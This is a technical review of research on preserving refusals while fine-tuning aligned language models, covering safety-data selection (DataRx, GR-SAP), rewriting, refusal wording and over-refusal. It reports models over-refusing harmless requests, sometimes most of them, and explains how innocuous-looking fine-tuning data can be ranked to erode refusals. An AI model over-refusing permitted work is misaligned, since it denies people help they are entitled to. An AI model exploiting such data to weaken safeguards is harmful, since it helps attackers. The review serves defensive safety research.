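For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had Alpaca-7B, a model with weak safety training, answer provocative questions from earlier collections. Crowdworkers then labelled each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe. In the larger of the two releases, 55% of the 333,963 labelled pairs are unsafe. The unsafe pairs are useful because the dataset's purposes include training moderation tools and models that rank answers, which need bad answers as well as good ones.

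*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes another dataset for training moderation models, built at NVIDIA. Most of the dataset's responses came from an early Mistral model that complied with many harmful requests. To correct the balance, the team had Google's Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 refusals, which make up 30% of the 17,368 prompt-response pairs.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, compared the two datasets as sources of safety examples. After removing every pair labelled unsafe, they fine-tuned four models on each of five harmless tasks, with safety examples making up 10% of the training set. They ran each experiment three times. The table gives the average share of harmful answers on four safety tests.

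| Model | No safety data (%) | Aegis (%) | BeaverTails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 |

BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe, and the standard deviation across runs was about 2 points or less. Aegis made three models safer but made OLMo, which was already the safest, slightly less safe. OLMo is the only one of the four whose developers published the original safety training data, and mixing that data back in lowered its rate to 0.60%.

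Removing the pairs labelled unsafe was not enough, because the remaining pairs could still train the model to comply with hostile prompts. Crowdworkers labelled a pair safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, so a response could qualify by answering a provocative question rather than refusing it. They also agreed with one another on this label only 82% of the time, so some harmful answers probably remained.

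Pham's team took questions from question-answer pairs labelled unsafe and had GPT-4o mini replace the answers with refusals. This produced about 3,000 examples for roughly $0.70. At every dose they tried, the rewritten examples led to a lower ASR than pairs that BeaverTails had labelled safe.

### Prompts that the model gets wrong

Even a good refusal example adds little if the model already refuses the request, because training on it barely changes the model. Refusals of requests that the model currently answers should be more useful.

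Zhang and colleagues tested this idea before they designed DataRx. They gave three aligned models the harmful prompts from Aegis and, for each model, separated the easy prompts, which it refused, from the hard ones, which it answered unsafely. They then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so the two training sets differed only in their prompts. All three models had a lower ASR after training with the hard prompts than with the easy ones.

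Fang's team found a larger effect with a different method, GR-SAP, in which the aligned model writes harmful requests in 38 categories and then answers them. WildGuard flags the unsafe answers, typically fewer than 10% of the total. When the team discarded the flagged examples, 4.99% of the fine-tuned Llama 3's answers were harmful. The rate was 0.58% when they instead replaced the flagged answers with refusals and let these cases make up as much as half of the safety examples.

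In one flagged case, Llama 3 had agreed to write a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. Training the model to refuse this request may lower the measured harm, but many users would consider that over-refusal, which the GR-SAP experiments did not measure.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 answers to each jailbreak prompt and ranked the prompts by how often the answers were harmful. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either the hardest half or a random half, each mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Training on the hardest half gave an attack success rate of 5.1%, against 7.9% for the random half, but the model also refused 49% of harmless jailbreak-like test prompts instead of 30%. A smaller Llama model showed the same trade-off. These runs included no customer task, so they show how training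 on hard prompts affects refusals, but not how well it preserves them during fine-tuning on one.

### How DataRx ranks the candidates

DataRx uses the model's hidden states to give every candidate a continuous score, whereas dividing prompts into easy and hard ones treats all failures alike.

The method starts with two anchor sets, small reference sets that it compares other examples against. One contains 100 harmful requests with refusals, and the other contains 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Both cover the same 20 categories of harm, with five examples from each. DataRx runs each request and its response through the model and records the final token's hidden state at every layer. Averaging these states within each set gives a refusal centre $C_r^l$ and a compliance centre $C_c^l$ for each layer $l$.

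For any pair $d$ of a request and a response, with hidden state $h^l(d)$, the refusal score in layer $l$ is a difference of cosine similarities,

$$s^l(d) = \cos\big(h^l(d), C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(d), C_c^l\big).$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score means the pair is closer in direction to the refusals than to the compliant answers. The overall refusal score $R(d)$ is the average over all $L$ layers, so there is no need to decide which layer matters most.

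DataRx then has the aligned model answer each candidate request $x_i$ itself. The candidate's final score is the gap between the dataset's reference response and the model's own response:

$$\text{gap}_i = R\big(x_i, y_i^{\text{reference}}\big) - R\big(x_i, y_i^{\text{own}}\big).$$

The provider adds the candidates with the largest gaps, after excluding everything except refusals of harmful requests.

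As an example, suppose the model has one layer and each hidden state contains two numbers. Let the refusal centre be (1, 0) and the compliance centre be (0.6, 0.8). All vectors in this example have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product.

- **Reference response.** The dataset's refusal lies at (0.96, 0.28). Its similarity to the refusal centre is 0.96 and to the compliance centre 0.80, so its score is 0.16.
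- **The model's own response.** The model answers the request, and its response lies at (0.8, 0.6). The similarities are 0.80 and 0.96, so the score is -0.16.
- **Gap.** The gap is 0.16 - (-0.16) = 0.32, which puts this candidate high in the ranking.

If the model had refused so clearly that its response lay exactly at the refusal centre, its score would have been 1 - 0.6 = 0.40. The gap would then have been -0.24, and DataRx would have ranked the candidate low.

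Real gaps are similar in size. One of the highest-ranked candidates is a request for instructions on defacing Mount Rushmore. The reference refusal scored 0.140 and the model's own response scored -0.100, a gap of 0.240. For a request about robbing the Louvre, which the model refused outright, the gap was -0.024.

The model's response about Mount Rushmore praised the question, then warned that defacing the monument is illegal. According to Zhang's team, it also contained harmful suggestions. Another top-ranked response began with a similar warning. The score therefore seems to depend partly on how bluntly the model refuses, so selecting examples by score may favour curt refusals over cautious engagement.

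The ranking depends on the aligned model and the pool of safety examples but not on the customer's data. A provider can therefore compute it once per model, by generating one response per candidate example, and use it for every job. However, DataRx measures weaknesses that exist before fine-tuning, and a particular customer's data may create different ones.

### One safety example per hundred

For the main test, Zhang's team fine-tuned three models on seven tasks: two kinds of mathematics, sentence completion, commonsense reasoning, medical questions, programming, and translation from English to Chinese. They trained with LoRA for one epoch at a learning rate of 2e-4, the more damaging of the two rates they had studied. They added one safety example per 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 per run. A judge model labelled the answers to harmful requests from DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI.

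The table gives ASR averaged over the three sets and seven tasks. In each cell, the first figure is for safety examples from BeaverTails and the second for examples from Aegis.

| Safety examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 19.06 | 78.75 |
| Random | 59.23 / 7.50 | 50.08 / 13.77 | 88.31 / 37.77 |
| Longest responses | 50.19 / 53.74 | 56.74 / 57.25 | 86.44 / 83.11 |
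| Category-balanced refusals | 27.89 / 6.04 | 22.65 / 5.65 | 71.72 / 32.90 |
| Rewritten in the task's format | 20.46 / 6.07 | 17.69 / 9.59 | 72.59 / 30.14 |
| Self-distilled | 21.50 / 12.22 | 35.38 / 20.72 | 82.21 / 39.90 |
| DataRx | 13.70 / 4.31 | 12.29 / 4.64 | 62.43 / 29.96 |

The paper's abstract highlights a fall in ASR from 59.23% to 13.70% for Llama 3, but most of that fall only reverses the increase caused by the random BeaverTails examples. Compared with adding no safety data, DataRx lowered ASR by 6.5 points.

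The random baseline is also weak. Zhang's team do not say whether they first removed the BeaverTails pairs labelled unsafe. If they did not, about half of the random examples trained the model to give harmful answers. Category-balanced refusals, selected by Pham's method, are a fairer comparison because DataRx also considers only refusals. They brought Llama 3 down to 27.89%, more than two-thirds of the way from the random result to DataRx's. The ranking accounts for at most the remaining 14 points. Even these refusals left Llama 3 less safe than adding nothing, so on this dataset the added examples improved safety only when the ranking was used to select them.

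The ranking has much less room to improve results with Aegis, where random examples already reduced Llama 3's ASR to 7.50%. Balanced refusals reduced it to 6.04% and DataRx to 4.31%. Zhang's team don't report how much these results varied across repeated runs. Cao and colleagues found that in 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, changing only the random seed could change whether refusals counted as weakened. Averaging over seven tasks removes some of this noise, but a difference of one or two points could still be due to chance.

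The choice of dataset often mattered more than the choice of examples within it. Random examples from Aegis protected Llama 3 and Mistral better than DataRx's selection from BeaverTails, and did about as well for Qwen. But a good dataset doesn't help if the selection rule is bad. Choosing the longest responses from Aegis raised Llama 3's ASR to 53.74%. Zhang's team suggest that long responses carry no stronger refusal signal than short ones, because the first few words largely determine a refusal. A simpler explanation is that many of the long responses in Aegis comply with the request instead of refusing.

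With DataRx and BeaverTails, Mistral still answered 62.43% of harmful requests. It was weakly aligned before fine-tuning, so there were few refusals to preserve. Adding Aegis examples could produce some new refusals, but only with certain fine-tuning tasks. With DataRx and Aegis, the attack success rate was 3% after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning and 68% after fine-tuning on programming.

Llama 3 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its ASR with DataRx and Aegis was about 1% on five tasks but 15% after programming and 10.6% after translation. Response length may partly explain this, since one refusal per hundred examples contributes much less of the loss when the other examples are long programs or translated paragraphs than when they are one-letter answers. But length cannot explain everything, because adding random BeaverTails examples raised Llama 3's ASR after programming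 from 28% to 66%.

An ablation, a test that removes one component of a method, compared choosing examples by the full DataRx score (the gap) with choosing them by the refusal score of the reference response alone. With 100 BeaverTails examples, Llama 3 had an ASR of 3.22% using the gap and 6.74% using the reference response alone. The gap gave a lower ASR for all three models with both datasets, by 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points. The low figures suggest a different set-up from the main test, so they are comparable only with each other.

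Task accuracy mostly changed by 2 points or less, whichever safety examples the team added. The clearest exception was Mistral on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 54.4% to 51.2% with DataRx and BeaverTails. Some of the accuracy figures look unreliable. For both Llama 3 and Qwen, DataRx has the same accuracy with BeaverTails as with Aegis on six of the seven tasks. Separate runs on different data are unlikely to match so closely, so one set of figures was probably copied from the other. The paper also gives two ASR figures for DataRx on Llama 3 with BeaverTails, 13.70% in the main results and 17.19% in a later comparison, and doesn't explain the difference.

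### Rewriting examples instead of choosing them

Eiras and colleagues changed the safety examples instead of selecting among them. Their method gives a second language model a few samples of the customer's data and asks it to rewrite the safety examples in the same format and style, keeping the harmful request and the safe response. If the customer's file consists of questions with two possible solutions, the safety examples take that form too. This should protect better against harmful requests that resemble the customer's task, where ordinary safety examples work poorly.

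Llama 2 had stayed safe after fine-tuning on these tasks in their usual format. To test the defence, the team therefore reworded the harmless task data as a malicious customer might, so that training on it weakened refusals. With the most damaging wording, GPT-3.5's ASR on AdvBench's harmful instructions rose from 0% to 56%. Making ordinary safety examples 10% of the data reduced ASR to 24%, and using rewritten safety examples instead reduced it to 0%. Accuracy on the task was about 84% to 85% in all three cases. With another wording, rewritten safety examples also reduced ASR to 0% but lowered accuracy from 76% to 69%.

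In Llama 2, rewritten examples reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 5% in most cases when they made up only 1% of the data. With one of the wordings, ordinary safety examples did not reduce ASR below 40% even when they made up half of the data. Models trained on rewritten examples also tended to refuse more harmless XSTest prompts than those trained on ordinary safety examples.

In the DataRx comparison, where the task data were not adversarial, rewriting beat random selection for every model and both datasets. For Mistral with Aegis, it roughly matched DataRx (30.14% against 29.96%). The improvement was largest with BeaverTails, possibly because the rewriting model replaced some harmful answers with refusals. But most of the test requests were direct, so these results don't show how well rewriting protects against harmful requests written in the style of the task.

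Unlike a fixed ranking, rewriting must be redone for every job. A malicious customer could also exploit it, Eiras's team warn, by designing training data that make the rewriting model produce harmful answers instead of safe ones.

Self-distillation addresses a different mismatch, between the wording of the training responses and the model's own wording. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied it to the customer's data by having the aligned model rewrite each reference answer in its own words before fine-tuning. For mathematics problems, they kept a rewritten answer only if its final result was correct. Training on the rewritten answers should change the weights less than training on the originals.

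Llama-2-7B-Chat gave safe responses to 99.8% of AdvBench prompts before fine-tuning, 81.7% after training on Dolly, and 96.4% after training on a self-distilled version of Dolly. Responses counted as safe if keyword matching detected a refusal. With GSM8K, self-distillation raised the share of safe responses only from 82.1% to 87.1%, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 31.9% to 34.4%.

Zhang's team instead had the model rewrite the responses in the safety data, so their results don't test the original method. With BeaverTails, this self-distillation improved on random examples, which is plausible if an aligned model declines to repeat some of the harmful answers. With Aegis, it made all three models less safe than random examples did, and Qwen ended up slightly less safe than with no safety data. The results of the easy-and-hard experiment suggest why. A refusal in the model's own words is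 one it would probably have given anyway, and on requests it gets wrong, its rewritten response may be wrong too.

Safety examples can also be generated first and then selected. Zhang's team used the DataRx ranking to select from safety examples generated by GR-SAP. Compared with random selection, this lowered ASR from 11.99% to 3.40% for Llama 3 and from 9.97% to 4.73% for Qwen, but only from 53.67% to 50.33% for Mistral.

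## How much over-refusal the added safety data causes

The experiments on choosing safety examples ranked them by attack success rate (ASR) and then checked accuracy on the customer's task. Neither measure detects over-refusal. Measuring that requires testing the model on a separate set of harmless prompts.

### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

XSTest's 250 safe prompts use words typical of harmful ones, as in a question about how to blow up a balloon. *XSTest* (2023), the paper that introduced the test, describes a version of Llama 2 that called such questions "not meaningful" and did not answer them. It attributes this to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts more to words like "kill" or "blow up" than to what the user wants. OKTest is a similar set of a few hundred prompts, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts written by a language model. Some papers report the compliance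 rate, the share of these harmless prompts that a model answers, instead of the share it refuses.

The measured over-refusal rate depends heavily on the test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the DataRx team, built a harder test, *FalseReject*, by having language models write harmless requests that sound harmful. They kept only the requests that at least one of four chat models refused, and human annotators then checked the 1,100 test prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 48.1% of the FalseReject test, compared with 3.5% of a sample from OR-Bench, 8.8% of XSTest and 21% of OKTest. The FalseReject figure is high partly because the team selected prompts that provoke refusals.

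The measured over-refusal rate also depends on the judge, because some answers only look helpful. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model apologised for having no physical abilities and then gave general tips. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a strict judge that counts any answer with a disclaimer or ethical warning as a refusal, even when the requested information follows. For one of the paper's fine-tuned models, compliance on XSTest's safe prompts was 71% when rated by this judge, 74% by human annotators and 81% by a more lenient judge.

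### The mixing ratio on GSM8K

In the DataRx experiments, Zhang and colleagues also varied the ratio of safety examples to GSM8K problems for their three models. They measured both ASR and over-refusal on XSTest, using the moderation model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B to judge the XSTest answers. Lower ASR generally came with higher over-refusal. The team published these results only as graphs, so the direction of the trade-off is clearer than its size.

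The team suggests that larger amounts of Aegis data sometimes raised ASR again because the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to those. Larger shares of BeaverTails examples made the models less safe, although selecting the examples with DataRx reduced this effect. On this task, then, there was little reason to add more than a small amount of safety data, even ignoring the harmless requests that a larger amount would cause the model to refuse.

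The team's main comparison of selection methods includes no over-refusal figures, so some of DataRx's small lead over category-balanced refusals from Aegis could come from models refusing more requests of every kind.

### Refusing, explaining, or both

The wording of the safety responses also affects over-refusal. Most responses in Bianchi's safety data first decline the request and then explain why. Kim and Kim had a larger Llama model rewrite the responses in 256 of these examples in three ways: the refusal sentence alone, the reason alone, or the refusal followed by the reason. For a request about making counterfeit money, a reason-only response begins by explaining that counterfeiting is illegal and can bring serious consequences, without ever stating that the model cannot help.

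They added each version to 1,024 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for ten epochs, using a memory-saving form of LoRA. They later increased the safety examples to as many as 2,048. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first figure in each cell is compliance with XSTest's safe prompts, where higher is better. The figures in brackets are compliance with harmful requests from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, where lower is better.

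| Safety examples | Refusal only (%) | Reason only (%) | Refusal and reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 (3, 2) | 71 (2, 6) | 39 (2, 2) |
| 512 | 32 (0, 0) | 75 (2, 4) | 37 (1, 1) |
| 1,024 | 24 (1, 0) | 71 (3, 1) | 36 (0, 2) |
| 2,048 | 16 (1, 0) | 70 (2, 0) | 35 (0, 1) |

With 2,048 bare refusals, the model refused or hedged on 84% of the harmless prompts, while harmful compliance was only two percentage points lower on each set than with 256. Training on reasons alone kept compliance with harmless prompts near 70% regardless of the number of examples. It led to more compliance with MaliciousInstruct requests at the two smaller sizes: 6% against 2% with 256 examples, and 4% against 0% or 1% with 512. This difference disappeared from 1,024 examples on.

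The other three base models also over-refused least when trained on reasons alone, though less steadily. As the number of examples rose from 256 to 2,048, compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 75% to 68% for Mistral, from 68% to 60% for Gemma and from 65% to 54% for Qwen. The loss of safety was sometimes larger as well. With 512 reason-only examples, Mistral answered 12% of MaliciousInstruct's prompts and Gemma 11%, compared with 3% and 6% when the training responses also contained a refusal. On four broader safety tests, which included jailbreaks, reason-only training was about as safe as training on refusals with reasons.

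Reason-only training also had the advantage in models much larger than those used in most research on these defences. With 256 examples, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 75% of the safe prompts after reason-only training and 50% after training on refusals with reasons. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 79% and 42%.

Reasons that named the requested act worked better than generic ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, they raised compliance with safe prompts from 66% to 80%, while compliance with harmful prompts from MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 5%.

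Kim and Kim describe the effect on general ability as negligible, and the averages over six benchmarks were close, but individual scores differed more. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 69% with reasons alone and 76% with refusals and reasons, while Gemma scored 65% with reasons alone and 59% with both. A provider who adopted reason-only responses would still need to check performance on the customer's own task.

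### Why a fixed opening spreads

Kim and Kim propose that repeated refusal sentences teach the model to react to superficial cues. If every training prompt about killing or stealing leads to "I'm sorry", the model can predict that opening from a few words in the prompt and needs to learn little about the user's intent. Moving the refusal from the beginning of the training response to the end raised Llama's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 39% to 60%, although the response contained nearly the same text.

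Even an opening that was not a refusal reduced compliance, which fell from 71% to 44% when every reason began with "Thank you for asking!" This may be because the phrase distinguished the safety responses from the Alpaca ones, so the model learned to choose between the two kinds at the first word. Varying the refusal across 15 phrasings raised Llama's compliance from 39% to 55% but left Gemma's at 44%. Response length does not explain the pattern, because compliance was 74% when the reasons were cut to one sentence, about as long as the bare refusals.

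Kim and Kim also measured how certain the model was about its first token, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of each possible token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the model spreads probability over more of them. On AdvBench, average entropy was 0.04 after training on refusals with reasons and 1.11 after training on reasons alone. A value of 0.04 corresponds to a probability above 99% for a single token. On XSTest's safe prompts the averages were 0.25 and 0.84, so the model trained with refusals was also quick to settle on an opening for harmless requests. On ordinary instructions the gap was much smaller, 0.62 against 0.76.

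The most direct test of the proposed cause used the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For each word, the researchers trained a model on responses that gave only reasons, but added a refusal to the start of the responses to the roughly 51 prompts containing that word. They then tested each model on 50 harmless prompts for each of the five words. Adding refusals for "shoot" reduced compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts from 88% to 72%, and adding them for "steal" reduced compliance with harmless "steal" prompts from 64% to 52%. Adding them for "money" reduced compliance with harmless "money" prompts from 60% to 36%, but compliance with those prompts also fell to 42% in each of the models trained with refusals for another word. Models therefore do learn to associate refusal with particular words, but this explains only part of the over-refusal.

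### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Another remedy is to train the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. In experiments on self-mined hardness, Gupta and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an already aligned model, on about 1,200 jailbreak prompts paired with the model's own safe answers. In other runs, they alternated these with an equal number of harmless prompts that used the same role-play and hypothetical framings. A control run used only ordinary harmless prompts.

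The table gives ASR on the WildJailbreak test, refusal rates on two sets of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, and the refusal rate on ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training prompts | ASR (%) | Refusal, jailbreak-like but harmless (%) | Refusal, ordinary harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5 | 22.4 / 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary harmless (control) | 12.8 | 32.4 / 28.4 | 4.7 |
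| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1 | 83.8 / 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1 | 78.6 / 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hardest jailbreaks + harmless look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 / 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random jailbreaks + harmless look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 / 39.8 | 16.7 |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the model refuse about four in five harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, and about a third of ordinary requests. Judging by the control run, LoRA training itself caused little of this. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts to between 30% and 51%, still above the original model's 20% to 22%, while the attack success rate (ASR) rose by 3 to 5 points. On another jailbreak test, the model trained on random jailbreaks and look-alikes had an ASR of 4.4%, slightly above the original model's 3.2%, so the whole safety gain was lost on that test.

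The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over-refused more. Its refusal rate on jailbreak-like harmless prompts rose from 14–22% to 90–94% with only jailbreaks added, and was still 52–72% with the look-alikes added too. Gupta's team suggests that a model needs a certain capacity to learn the distinction, but two models from one family are weak evidence for that.

Harmless examples that resemble harmful prompts limit over-refusal better than ordinary instructions do. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), training on harmful prompts with refusals caused strong over-refusal even when the data also included about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Using 248 harmless examples built from wording in the harmful prompts gave a much better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The Alpaca result is consistent with the exaggerated caution in Bianchi's models, which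 were also trained on thousands of Alpaca examples.

Over-refusal also depends on where the helpful answers come from. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own verified helpful answers instead of ones from an existing dataset. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one training setup and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, while unsafe answers rose modestly. Compared with training on refusals alone, adding harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording reduced both over-refusal and unsafe answers. Adding general helpful examples as well reduced over-refusal further but undid some of the reduction in unsafe answers.

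There is little evidence on the best ratio of safety examples to look-alikes. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples against over-refusal and found a good balance at 1,200 of each. Gupta's team also used equal numbers but tried no other ratio.

Responses in the FalseReject training set separate the safe and unsafe readings of a request and answer the safe one. Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones, making them about 10% of the mix, and fine-tuned base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3-8B, the share of useful answers rose from 45% to 65% on a hard subset of OR-Bench and from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test. Scores on four sets of harmful requests stayed at 95% or above, and GSM8K accuracy hardly changed.

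When the general data was reasoning problems, the same 10% share of FalseReject examples raised the rate of safe responses to AdvBench from 17% to 100%, even though the added prompts were harmless. However, the scoring counts a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts, which is the kind of answer the examples teach. The team tested only the 90:10 split, so the results show that a 10% share can work, but not which share works best.

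### Applying the results to a customer's file

*Refuse without Refusal* and *Self-Mined Hardness* study how to make models safer, not how to protect an aligned model while it learns a customer's task. Their over-refusal rates should not be used to predict the effect of mixing safety data into a customer's training set. Safety examples made up 20% to 67% of Kim and Kim's training sets and at least half of Gupta's, against about 1% in the main DataRx runs. Kim and Kim also started with base models. Under their strict judge, Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 85% of XSTest's safe prompts, more than any version they trained from the base model. A customer's fine-tuning starts with a model that can already tell safe requests from harmful ones, and only has to preserve that ability.

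The findings about composition are more likely to carry over. Harmless examples in a customer's file probably won't prevent over-refusal on their own, since thousands of Alpaca examples did not. A provider could add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to its fixed set of safety examples and reuse the whole set for every job. It also has reason to avoid repeating a single stock refusal. DataRx used one in its comparison of easy and hard prompts, and in Kim and Kim's experiments, bare refusals caused the most over-refusal when added in large amounts.

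Dropping the refusal sentence altogether is riskier. Aligned models usually begin refusals with one, so training a model to open differently might disturb the behaviour that mixing is meant to preserve. Selection would also need to change, because DataRx ranks responses by their similarity to known refusals and might pass over good explanations. So would evaluation, because keyword matching would count many responses that only give reasons as successful attacks.

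Gupta's control run is the closest of these experiments to an ordinary benign fine-tune. Training on harmless prompts with the model's own answers raised the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, from 1.1% to 6.8%. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks by 8 to 10 points, even though the data contained no safety examples. A test of mixing therefore needs to measure over-refusal after fine-tuning without the safety examples too. Otherwise, researchers may attribute refusals to the safety examples when the customer's own data caused them.

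## Scoring harmless examples by their similarity to harmful ones

A provider can filter out the harmless examples that most weaken the model's refusals, instead of adding refusals to a customer's fine-tuning file. A content screen can't find these examples because they contain nothing to flag, so the provider has to look at how each one affects the model.

Similarity-based filtering began with *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024). Qi and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that an attacker might search for the harmless data that do the most damage, and *What is in Your Safe Data?* carried out that search on Alpaca and Dolly. It scores each harmless example by how closely it resembles a few openly harmful ones, using measurements from inside the model rather than the wording. Later papers mostly use the method as a baseline to improve on, but defenders can still use it to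 learn what kind of harmless data weakens refusals.

Before scoring anything, the team used keywords to remove malicious prompts, harmful content and existing safety examples from both datasets.

### Two ways to measure similarity

The methods start from an anchor set of ten harmful requests with harmful answers, all about illegal activities. The ten come from 100 such examples that Qi's team compiled.

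Like DataRx, representation matching represents a request and its answer by the hidden state of the answer's last token, but it uses only the final layer. For each harmful example, it selects the harmless examples whose hidden states have the highest cosine similarity to that example's. This takes one pass through the model per example. The team hypothesized that examples with similar hidden states would change the weights in similar ways, but nothing guarantees this.

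Gradient matching estimates the effect on the weights directly. Write $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on a single example. One step of gradient descent on a harmless example $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights from $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta).$$

This step lowers the loss on $z$, but it also changes the loss on every other example, including a harmful answer $z'$. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line over that short distance, gives

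$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \nabla \ell(z';\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

Substituting the step for $\theta'-\theta$ and rearranging,

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla \ell(z';\theta).$$

The left-hand side is the fall in the loss on the harmful answer, and a lower loss means the answer has become more probable. A harmless example is therefore risky if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of a harmful answer, because training on it also makes the harmful answer more probable.

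Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived this estimate in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* and used it to find mislabelled training data. The estimate's error grows with the square of the step size. On a small network (240,000 weights) for recognising handwritten digits, they found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss.

Fine-tuning a chat model is more complicated, because a run takes many steps and each step averages over a batch of examples. Most runs also use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the change to every weight according to earlier gradients. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted the formula to Adam to choose training data for particular skills, and summed the similarities measured at several points in a short trial run. He and colleagues simplified this by using plain gradients, taken only at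 the start of training.

They kept LESS's correction for answer length, which scales all gradients to the same size. Without it, the raw product favours short answers, because an example's gradient is an average over its tokens and tends to be smaller for long answers. They also computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

### Why the score needs a safe anchor

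Similarity to harmful answers alone was a poor predictor of which harmless examples would weaken a model's refusals. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca this way and trained Llama 2 on the top 100 examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 46.6%. Training on the bottom 100, which should have been the safest, led to a higher ASR of 53.1%. Dolly showed a wider gap in the same direction, with 4.9% for the top 100 and 47.9% for the bottom 100.

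The team therefore added a second anchor set, consisting of the same ten harmful requests paired with safe responses. Some were stock refusals and others explained in varied ways why the model would not help. With $g(z)$ for the rescaled gradient of an example, and $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ for the average gradients of the two anchor sets, the score is

$$\text{score}(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

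By the approximation above, the first term estimates how much training on $z$ lowers the loss on harmful answers, and the second estimates how much it lowers the loss on safe responses. The difference estimates how much the example shifts the model from refusing these requests toward answering them. Both anchor sets contain the same requests, so whatever their gradients have in common cancels out.

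Suppose that gradients have only two coordinates, with $g_{\text{harm}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 1)$, and compare two harmless examples.

- **Example A** has the gradient (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity to the harmful anchor is 0.8 and to the safe anchor 0.6, so its score is 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2.
- **Example B** has the gradient (0.6, -0.8). Its similarity to the harmful anchor is only 0.6, but its similarity to the safe anchor is -0.8, so its score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

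A filter with only the harmful anchor would rank A as riskier than B. But training on A makes both harmful answers and refusals more probable, and the two effects nearly cancel. Training on B makes harmful answers more probable and refusals less probable, so B is the example to remove. Examples like A might explain why the Dolly examples ranked highest with the single anchor were so safe. The team did not test this and attributed the failure to unidentified confounding factors.

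### What 100 examples did to Llama 2

To test the rankings, He and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples. Each run lasted five epochs with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 5e-5, or only 25 updates to the weights. They then gave the model AdvBench's harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 rate the answers from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as a successful attack. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) and standard deviation over five runs. "Top" and "bottom" refer to the two-anchor score.

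| Training data | Alpaca (%) | Dolly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 ± 8.6 | 8.2 ± 5.0 |
| 100 selected by hidden states | 71.0 ± 2.0 | 31.8 ± 6.0 |
| Top 100 | 66.5 ± 5.5 | 53.3 ± 17.4 |
| Bottom 100 | 3.8 ± 1.3 | 17.5 ± 12.0 |
| Whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6 ± 9.2 | 44.8 ± 8.2 |

The original model's attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%, so the top-scored harmless examples from Alpaca did about as much damage as openly harmful data. They also did more damage than training on all of Alpaca, which took roughly 400 updates at the larger batch size of 128.

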